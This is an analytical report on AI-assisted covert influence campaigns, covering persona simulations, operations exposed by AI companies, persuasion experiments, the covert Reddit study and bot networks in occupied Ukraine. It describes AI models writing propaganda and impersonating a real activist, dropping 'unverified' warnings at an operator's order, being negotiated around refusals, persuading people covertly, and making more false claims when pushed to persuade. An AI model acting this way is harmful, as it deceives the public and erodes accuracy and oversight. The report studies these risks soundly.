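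These studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a war zone would still be a hard case. As the Afghan survey researchers found, people there have good reason to hide their opinions, so there is less honest text for a model to learn from and no easy survey to check it against. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that an AI asked about a little-studied country is likely to tell officials "what they already want to hear".

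Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built something close to what SOCOM describes. They filled a simulated social network with 10,000 AI-driven civilians, then added 1,000 AI-driven operators who pushed a message. A manager program, invisible to the civilians, guided the operators through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian came across a post, a language model judged the post and the civilian's score changed by

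Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge finds the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, and *u* is a weight for how much that civilian's views tend to move. Repeat viewings of the same post lower *r*. *λ* sets how fast this attitude changes, *d* is the direction in which the post pushes, and *γ* is the judge's confidence. If *p* is 0.5, *τ* is 0.4, *λ* is 0.1, *γ* is 0.8 and the rest are 1, the product is 0.016, so a civilian who starts at 5 moves to 5.016. If the civilian has no trust in the source, *τ* is 0 and the attitude does not change.

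The researchers also ran the same simulated town without the operators and subtracted any change that occurred there. Across 13 pairs of runs, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. These shifts on a ten-point scale are small, given that there was one operator for every ten civilians and about half the civilians interacted with one. At that ratio, a town of 50,000 would need 5,000 personas.

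Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. One reason is the formula. If its other terms are never negative, as their descriptions suggest, a clumsy post can fail to change a simulated civilian's attitude but can't shift it in the opposite direction. A planner who relied on such a simulation would see little sign of backlash, because the formula leaves out the most direct way for it to happen. The results also don't show that trust is easier to destroy than to build, since the two campaigns differed in subject and in how many attitudes they targeted. Neither campaign tried to raise trust in public institutions, which a stabilization force would need to do.

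### Inventing the person and writing the words

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* reports on a 2024 list from Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most secretive American missions. The command wanted invented internet users, each with a set of facial expressions, photographs good enough for a government ID, and "selfie video" with matching backgrounds and sound. The only stated use is to "gather information from public online forums", so such a user might collect posts for the first step of a campaign without trying to persuade anyone.

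Besides a face, a persona needs to be able to hold a conversation. Olejnik tested whether small language models could stay in character while running on ordinary high-end computers. He wrote eight persona descriptions, each with a political position, a style and a tone, and took 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each of four models played every persona twice in every discussion, once answering the original post and once rebutting the comment that had changed the poster's mind, for a total of 11,520 replies.

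Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the persona's style, tone and political stance. Typical scores were between 4.1 and 4.3. The choice of model made little difference, while the choice of persona made a large one. Olejnik also measured how strongly each reply expressed the persona's ideology:

score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence and intensity run from 1 to 5, and the marker is 1 if the reply contains typical themes of the persona's ideology and 0 otherwise. A reply with an adherence of 5, an intensity of 4 and a marker of 1 scores 4.3 out of 4.6. The models averaged between 3.39 and 3.75 when they answered the original post and between 3.88 and 4.05 when they had an argument to rebut. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share of extreme replies rose from 42–64 percent to 69–85 percent.

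A conciliatory persona, which an army might use to calm a town, may hold up fairly well when residents argue back. Olejnik counted extreme replies only for personas that he had designed as extremists. The moderate, empathetic persona fitted its description better when the grader could see the whole exchange, while the sarcastic and condescending ones fitted theirs worse.

No human graded the replies. The grader was one of the four models that wrote them, although it didn't favour its own. The test was entirely in English. It shows that small models can stay in character, as judged by another model, but it doesn't show that they can fool people.

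In the operations that the AI companies uncovered, people usually decided what to say and used the model to write it. A Kenyan operator supplied topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets that were supposed to look spontaneous. The operator used the same method to advertise shops. In a Russian state-media case, the model flagged claims as unverified, but the operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

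Language is another weak point. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition. The text did not come from ChatGPT, which would rarely make such a mistake in a major language. Performance in smaller languages is less certain. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2024) tested models in more than a dozen African languages and found that they did much worse than in English or French. Models that anyone can download lagged well behind the best commercial ones. That gap may have narrowed since then, but it matters because a covert operator has good reason to prefer a downloadable model, whose use no company can monitor.

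An operator who doesn't speak the language can't tell when the model has made a mistake. Anthropic found that a Chinese government-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write messages in the local dialect to people in Syria and try to recruit them as informants. The operator checked the messages by asking Claude to play an Arabic-speaking expert. A second pass may catch some errors, but if the model misunderstands a local insult the first time, it could easily do so again.

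### Posting and answering back

SOCOM says in its 2025 list that the internet "moves too fast" for military staff to engage an audience adequately. It wants a program that can answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce material that its own side can cite. A SOCOM spokesman told The Intercept that Pentagon policy requires human oversight and decision-making for all such systems.

It's hard to have both speed and oversight. If 1,000 personas each write ten replies a day, they produce 10,000 replies. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check 960 in eight hours, so reading them all would take more than ten full-time reviewers who know the language. An army could hire them, but it would lose part of the labour saving that made agents attractive. If reviewers only check a sample, residents will receive promises and claims that nobody in the army has read.

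The operations that came to light varied in how much they automated. A man in rural Bangladesh automated nearly all of his. One program prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines and three invented news stories, and a second scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. The MEK-linked network involved more people, including a committee that approved content, but its agent could keep producing material without someone directing each session.

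That network also came closest to the long personal conversations that worry people about AI personas. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know this. Because the operators impersonated a real man, they could use the trust he had spent years earning. An invented neighbour would have to build trust from nothing, and the case doesn't show how well that would work.

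Automated replies can fail in ways that a leaflet can't. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that researchers have shown how easily outsiders can divert an AI agent from its task. For instance, a militia that suspected an account was an AI agent could try to provoke it into insulting the town's elders and then circulate the insult. Coordination also leaves traces. In September 2025, about 70 fake news sites that a French advertising agency ran with Claude's help published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

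AI companies can interrupt this work because their models sometimes refuse requests and their staff can close accounts. Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian operator in the Central African Republic who wanted the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysia case, the operator negotiated the wording after refusals and kept building the operation. Olejnik's small models, which could be used without any company's permission, never refused.

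### Counting the response

Operators count views and replies because it is easy, but these counts are weak evidence of what people believe, and operators can fake them. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each post or person should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. Its dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for a senior official. A client could not have told from those figures how many of the views and likes came from real people.

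Staff also have reasons to exaggerate. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America whose members used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Some reports took credit for events that the operation had not caused. AI makes this problem worse because it helps staff write fluent progress reports even when they have made no progress.

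Independent investigators often rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind, let alone whether it made residents more willing to report a bomb or use a court. IO Factory could run its town twice, with and without a campaign, and subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. None of the operations in the companies' reports appears to have had such a comparison.

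### Cheaper writing and scarce audiences

AI has sharply reduced the labour a campaign needs. The Bangladeshi operator alone produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Small groups can now attempt campaigns that once required a staffed office, and an army can produce separate messages for audiences it used to ignore.

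Writing is only part of a campaign's cost. If it takes half the budget, making it free lets the campaign do at most twice as much for the same money. The campaign still has to pay for accounts, airtime and people the audience already trusts. Residents also have no more time than before to read the additional posts, and rival campaigns benefit from the same savings.

Anthropic's nine cases show how uneven the results were:

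| Operation | Main channels | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | Four |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iranian messaging platforms, foreign social media | Three |
| False Bengali news | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok video | Three |
| Campaign for officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
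| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and linked X accounts | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | Two |
| MEK-linked network | Its own broadcasters, Instagram, Telegram, X | Two |
| Kenyan political posts | X | One |
| Russian state-media desks | State broadcasters and Telegram | Not rated |

The Central African case is also the closest to a stabilization operation. Russian fighters have supported the government there, first under the Wagner mercenary group and later under its successor, Africa Corps. Wagner created and funded the station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017, years before ChatGPT existed. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital used Claude to help write scripts, posts and staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". To listeners, the station seemed to be Central African.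 AI made the work cheaper, but the operation reached its audience through the radio station, and nobody has published evidence on whether listeners thought better of the Russians as a result. Owning a broadcaster does not guarantee reach, as the MEK-linked network's rating suggests.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how staff at what was probably a private contractor for Chinese provincial governments posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. A second group attacked American tariffs. Most of both groups' posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One. The Burke Institute did somewhat better, at the bottom of Category Three, with Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. ChatGPT had written only the institute's promotional posts,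 and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on its website were copies of other people's work.

The operations OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got further when they went through institutions people already listened to. The Russian operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. At least one event took place, a Polish outlet reported it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators' social media comments attracted few views or replies.

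## How far conversation with an AI changes people's beliefs

An operator can't tell from counts of views and replies whether anyone changed their mind. Experiments give much better evidence, because researchers decide at random who hears an argument and then ask everyone the same questions.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them either to chat with a model that argues for the statement or to join a control group, which might chat with a model about something harmless. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average apart from the conversation, so the difference between their average final ratings estimates the effect of the persuasion. The initial ratings make the estimate more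 precise and show who started out opposed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found an effect of 11.76 percentage points for one version of GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. If the control group finished with an average rating of 50, people who talked to that model would have finished with an average of 61.76. Everyone could have moved by about 12 points, or a quarter could have moved by 47 and the rest not at all, so the result doesn't mean that 12 percent changed sides.

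Researchers ask the same question again in a follow-up survey weeks or months later. If the gap has shrunk from 11.76 points to 4, about a third of the effect has lasted.

### From articles to arguments

Early experiments had people read text rather than converse with an AI. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, took articles from real covert campaigns and had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, write new ones making the same claims. Among Americans who read nothing, 24 percent agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and about 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

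In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024), about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that answered those reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

To learn what makes such conversations persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gathered 76,977 responses from British adults who talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and roughly 40 percent of the effect remained a month later. Argyle, Busby and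 colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. The advantage of conversation in the British trials was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

Tailoring the argument to the person helped surprisingly little. Giving the model a participant's opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. This casts doubt on one selling point of profiling systems such as GoLaxy's, though a profile may still help an operator decide whom to approach.

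The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values were less effective.

Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most, had the first model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised a small downloadable model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Covert operators may therefore not lose much persuasive power by avoiding commercial services.

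### More claims, more errors

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. They found that 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to pack in information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

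An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate, or roughly one error per conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Conversations with that combination averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, or between six and seven errors per conversation.

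False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more convincing. A model pushed to produce more facts probably runs out of good ones. An army could therefore insist on accuracy without necessarily persuading fewer people, but it would have to check the claims itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

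Residents of a town will sometimes find out later that they were told something false. A speaker may never face consequences for a false statistic about national tax policy, but someone who walks ten miles to a compensation office on the wrong day will remember who sent them.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change than opinions about policy. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues published trials in which a model argued for one candidate in a national election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, among more than 2,300 Americans, a model promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A model promoting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, though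 Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* gives a figure above two points.

The shifts were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. A smaller American trial, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, produced shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect on views of the American candidates remained a month later. They add that models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts.

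Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, while few had given much thought to psychedelics. People who have passed through a militia's checkpoint every day for three years have probably made up their minds about the militia too. If so, the small American figures are a better guide than the large ones to how far conversation with an AI would change beliefs in a contested town.

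### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had a record of changing minds, using almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them.

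| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters.

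A covert persona posing as a busy shopkeeper can't answer every message with an instant 300-word essay. To stay believable, it would have to give up the AI's main advantage, which is writing long replies quickly. It would still argue about as well as a champion debater, and an operator could run a thousand copies of it.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A force therefore can't count on a single conversation to secure residents' cooperation a year later.

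### The secret experiment on Reddit

Lin's participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, whereas a covert persona depends on people not knowing. One team tested covert persuasion by AI without asking anyone's permission.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Olejnik used for his persona tests. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a separate model guessed the other person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The instructions for writing the comments, which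 the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, barred the model from lying about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona" and describe that persona's past.

On ChangeMyView, people award a delta to a comment that has changed their view. The team's preliminary results covered 478 posts, less than half of those it had commented on, because it excluded posts that were later missing from the forum. AI comments tailored to the individual received a delta 18 percent of the time, generic AI comments 17 percent, and AI comments matched to the forum's community 9 percent. Human comments received one 3 percent of the time.

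The comparison that found AI up to six times as persuasive as people is weak. The posts that got human replies were not chosen at random, and many of the people who replied probably put in little effort. Everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counterarguments. Giving a delta takes almost no effort, and nobody checked a month later whether the change had lasted. The three versions differed in how they wrote, so comparing them doesn't show how much the invented identities contributed. However, the tiny gap between tailored and generic comments fits the British finding that tailoring adds little.

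The researchers contacted the forum's moderators, who told members about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the first reactions. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but said the importance of the topic justified it and that they had reviewed every comment for harm. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university called the risks minimal and said suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

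The university soon toughened its position. It told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, though the advice was not binding. It also told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left before the study began. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company removed the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Reddit said it had already spotted most of the accounts on its own. The researchers issued a fuller apology, stopped using the data and decided not to publish the paper.

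### When nobody has to listen

Almost all of these results come from people whom researchers paid to hold a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when the subject has to come up naturally. They recruited American voters to use a chatbot they had built to work like any commercial assistant. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing, whenever a conversation allowed it, against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

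Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a five-point scale. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

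One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points. If the assignment could affect opinions only through those arguments, the effect on people who heard one because of it was about 0.07 (0.034 divided by 0.51), a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time. People in the hidden-persuasion group were also more likely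 to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

Unlike an assistant, a persona on social media can raise the subject itself. But Velez and colleagues paid their participants to have at least ten conversations a week, while an army's persona has to win attention from people who have no reason to give it. Audience figures from real campaigns suggest that most people don't give these personas their attention.

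### Distrust, fear and a dead phone signal

Residents may also know or suspect who is behind a message. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their political party. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among those who saw the strongest one. Warned participants wrote more and argued harder. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, likewise found that a short general warning gave people some protection.

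Most of the persuasive effect persisted despite even the strongest warning, which might encourage an army that plans to disclose its sponsorship. But people who know that a chatbot's owner bombed their street have much more reason to distrust it than people who suspect it of favouring the other party. In the Afghan survey experiment, people whom NATO's force had harmed supported it less. An army can avoid this problem by hiding its sponsorship, but only for as long as the secret holds. Hiding the fact that the speaker is an AI probably matters less, since Waldron describes a study in which AI arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

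Fear makes persuasion harder to achieve and, as in the Afghan surveys, harder to measure. British participants risked nothing by rating a statement honestly, while a resident of a contested town may give whatever answer seems safest. Indirect questions can reduce that problem, but they don't help with residents who avoid talking to the AI because a soldier at a checkpoint might read their phone.

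The average effect across a town also depends on how many residents the phone network keeps online. Suppose a long conversation with a persona moves people by 10 points, half the town is online, and one in twenty of those people has such a conversation. The average shift across the town is 10 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.25 points. If someone shuts down the mobile network and only a tenth of residents can still connect, the average shift falls to 0.05 points. Doubling the model's persuasive effect would raise it only to 0.1 points.

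Language affects how much information a model has to draw on, as well as how fluently it writes. The Polish results suggest that AI persuasion isn't limited to English-speaking countries, but Poland has a large national press that models can learn from. In the trials, models persuaded people by supplying many facts. A model can draw on thousands of articles about British hospitals, but it may have almost no information about a land dispute between two villages. Instructions to supply facts would then push it to invent them when talking to people who know the land in question.

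Researchers have also used AI for a different purpose, to help people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict find common ground. For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank, between April and July 2024. They produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 percent of participants on each side supported. An earlier project, *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), paired 48 Israeli Arabs with 48 Israeli Jews, all students at the University of Haifa, and asked how willing they were to hear more from the other side.

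Both projects show that people close to a conflict will take part in conversations that software helps to run. But the peacebuilders were already looking for agreement, and neither project involved a combatant trying to persuade anyone. A hostile resident might respond quite differently to an army's chatbot.

### From an opinion to a dangerous phone call

A stabilization force ultimately needs people to act, for example by reporting a bomb or testifying in court. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

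However, the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's views but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An army that chose an AI agent for how well it changed attitudes could therefore end up with one poorly suited to getting tips.

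The team found a similar short-term effect on donations. After talking with an AI, people gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than after talking with a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Signing a petition in Britain takes a minute and is safe, but the farmer in the information-sharing model faces a reprisal if the rebels learn that he talked. No trial has involved a comparable risk. If the petition results apply here at all, they suggest that an AI agent would have most success with residents who already want to help but haven't yet done so.

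## Two documented wartime campaigns: occupied Ukraine and Iran

No persuasion trial has taken place in a war zone, so researchers have had to work from the posts that wartime operators left online. They have reconstructed two campaigns in unusual detail. One filled local comment sections in Russian-occupied Ukraine with praise for Russian rule. The other urged Iranians to overthrow their government while Israel was bombing Iran. Neither relied on the long conversations that changed minds in the trials.

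### A false majority

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia took control of most of what people in the occupied areas could watch and read. It blocked Ukrainian television, forced residents onto Russian phone networks, and set up local news channels on Telegram, a messaging app where anyone can follow a public channel and, if the owner allows it, comment on posts. *Digital occupation* (2025), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the company OpenMinds, examines thousands of automated accounts, or bots, that commented on channels in these areas.

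The report describes their work as manufactured consensus, which depends on what people believe about one another. A woman in Melitopol may know what she thinks of the occupation, but she can't safely ask her neighbours what they think. The comments under a local news post look like a sample of their opinions. If most of them thank the new administration, she may decide she is in the minority and say nothing. The next reader then finds even fewer honest comments to weigh against the false ones.

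Nobody in this example has come to like Russia more. DFRLab draws the same distinction, concluding that the network was trying to create the appearance of local agreement, not necessarily real agreement. It also cites research in which a visible majority emboldened people who shared its view and discouraged others from disagreeing.

Comments are an easy way to spread propaganda on Telegram because the app has no home feed that shows users unfamiliar channels. A new propaganda channel has to find its own followers, but a bot that comments on an existing channel gets an audience immediately. When Telegram deletes the bot's account, the operator can easily replace it.

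### How the researchers found 3,634 accounts

The researchers first collected 2.9 million comments from 110 channels, posted between January 2024 and April 2025. They looked for accounts that posted an extraordinary number of comments or repeated the same text, especially text that other accounts were also posting. This gave them 3,634 accounts and 96,684 comments. They then traced the same accounts through a larger archive and mapped another 144 channels in occupied areas, which brought the total there to 316,790 comments.

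The profiles offered further clues. Few accounts had photographs, and some showed a woman's face beside a man's name. Many had handles made of random letters. The user "kewalian" went by "Maria Gorbunova" in December 2024 and "Xaro. T" by May 2025. Posting times, once a good way to spot bots, did not help because these accounts posted at much the same hours as real people. Telegram's deletions also left a pattern, with 124 accounts stopping on 3 September 2024 and 159 new ones becoming active on 5 and 6 September.

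A search for volume and repetition will miss a bot that posts rarely and never repeats itself, and it may flag a paid human who pastes from a script. The report gives no error rate for this step. Its accuracy score of 0.96 out of 1 is for the software that recognised praise of Russia. The report also does not name the agency or company that ran the accounts.

OpenMinds also has commercial and political reasons to find a serious threat. It sells defences against authoritarian influence and works with more than 30 governments and organisations, including the governments of Ukraine and the United Kingdom. But the report explains its method step by step, so other researchers with access to the comments could repeat the count.

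The volume of bot comments is less alarming than the headline figure suggests. In the first 110 channels, bots wrote about 3.3 percent of all comments. Across all 254 channels, they averaged about 690 comments a day, or fewer than three per channel per day. These figures exclude anything Telegram had deleted before the researchers collected the data, and bot activity varied widely around the averages. Under one post on a channel named after the town of Enerhodar, bots had written five of the six comments, which would have looked to a reader like near-unanimous agreement among the town's residents.

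### Water, buses and gratitude

The researchers sorted the comments into 69 themes. These are some of the largest, together with smaller ones about daily life:

| Theme | Comments in channels of occupied areas |
|---|---|
| Criticism of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Ukraine's leaders | 48,044 |
| Government or humanitarian aid to residents | 10,576 |
| Restoring the water supply | 9,591 |
| Roads and public transport | 9,226 |
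| Safety and shelters | 9,140 |
| Doctors and medical care | 5,663 |
| Restoring electricity or gas | 5,423 |
| Jobs and incomes | 4,457 |

Attacks on Zelenskyy were by far the largest theme, but the same accounts attacked him everywhere. Messages in favour of Russia were more specific to the occupied areas, where they made up almost twice as large a share of the comments as in the other channels where these bots posted. In the spring of 2024, a separate group of accounts appeared that posted mainly praise, and mainly in the occupied areas. Coordinated comments about repaired pipes and new jobs began in early April.

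In channels based in Russia, the bots mostly reacted to events. When Ukrainian troops entered the Kursk region in the summer of 2024, the bots assured residents that emergency payments and hospitals were working normally. In the occupied areas, most peaks in activity came when the operators launched their own campaigns. In one at the end of May 2024, the bots thanked Vladimir Putin for bringing residents into a strong, modern state, and one version of the message appeared 34 times.

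Anyone who has planned a stabilization operation would recognize most of these themes. In the information-sharing model from Iraq, services make residents more willing to cooperate with whoever provides them. The bots advertised services but couldn't supply them, and many occupied towns still had trouble with water and power. Residents can check a claim about the water supply by turning on a tap, but a claim about how the rest of the town feels is much harder to check.

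The Moscow Times' *Online, Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation* describes Roman Koshelev, an invented 29-year-old on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, whose photograph came from a sports-nutrition channel. After power cuts across the Luhansk region, his account commented that walking around the house with candles was even romantic. The comment accepts that the power was out, since denying it would have been pointless, and suggests that other people don't mind much. Someone sitting in the dark can't easily disprove that.

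### Comments that nobody proofread

DFRLab found that the Telegram accounts left isolated comments and rarely engaged with other users, probably to avoid provoking replies that would contradict them. They were quite unlike the conversational personas that military planners hope to buy.

One account in the same report was an exception. On 11 May 2024 it posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats, one every 36 seconds for about 14 hours, and adapted its replies to earlier messages. Only 29 of those comments were in channels of the occupied areas. Telegram tends to remove accounts this active, so operators have a reason to make most of their bots post less often.

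Bots behave differently when the aim is to set an enemy's citizens against each other rather than to make an occupied town look as if it agrees with its occupier. For *Фабрика суспільної думки. Як діють боти на українському Ютубі* ("The factory of public opinion. How bots operate on Ukrainian YouTube", 2026), Romanyshyn, Mikhalkov and colleagues analysed 94 million comments on Ukrainian YouTube channels and found that 42,000 bots had left more than 8 million of them. The bots discredited the army and government, and also provoked quarrels.

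About a third of the comments in the occupied areas (106,598) were unique. Operators can have a language model produce hundreds of versions of one message, which defeats a simple search for copied text. The researchers never saw the operators' software, but inferred that AI was involved because the writing combined correct grammar with strange word choices and nonsensical meanings.

Some of the comments ended up opposing Russia. The researchers don't explain why, but a model that repeatedly rewords the same sentence could easily drop a "not" or misinterpret sarcasm and still produce a fluent sentence. They concluded that nobody had proofread these comments. They don't report how many there were, so the reversals may have been too rare to matter. Still, the reversals show the risk of publishing machine-written text unread. An army that did this could attribute messages against its own side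 to supposed local supporters.

Later networks posted fewer repeated comments. In a study of Moldova that Kyiv Post (2025) republished, OpenMinds found 462 bots that wrote about 62,000 comments on Telegram in the weeks before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Eight of the accounts had also been active in channels of occupied Ukraine. Because 95 percent of the comments were unique, a search for identical comments would now find very little. The comparison is an imperfect measure of progress, since an election in Moldova and an occupation in Ukraine call for different messages.

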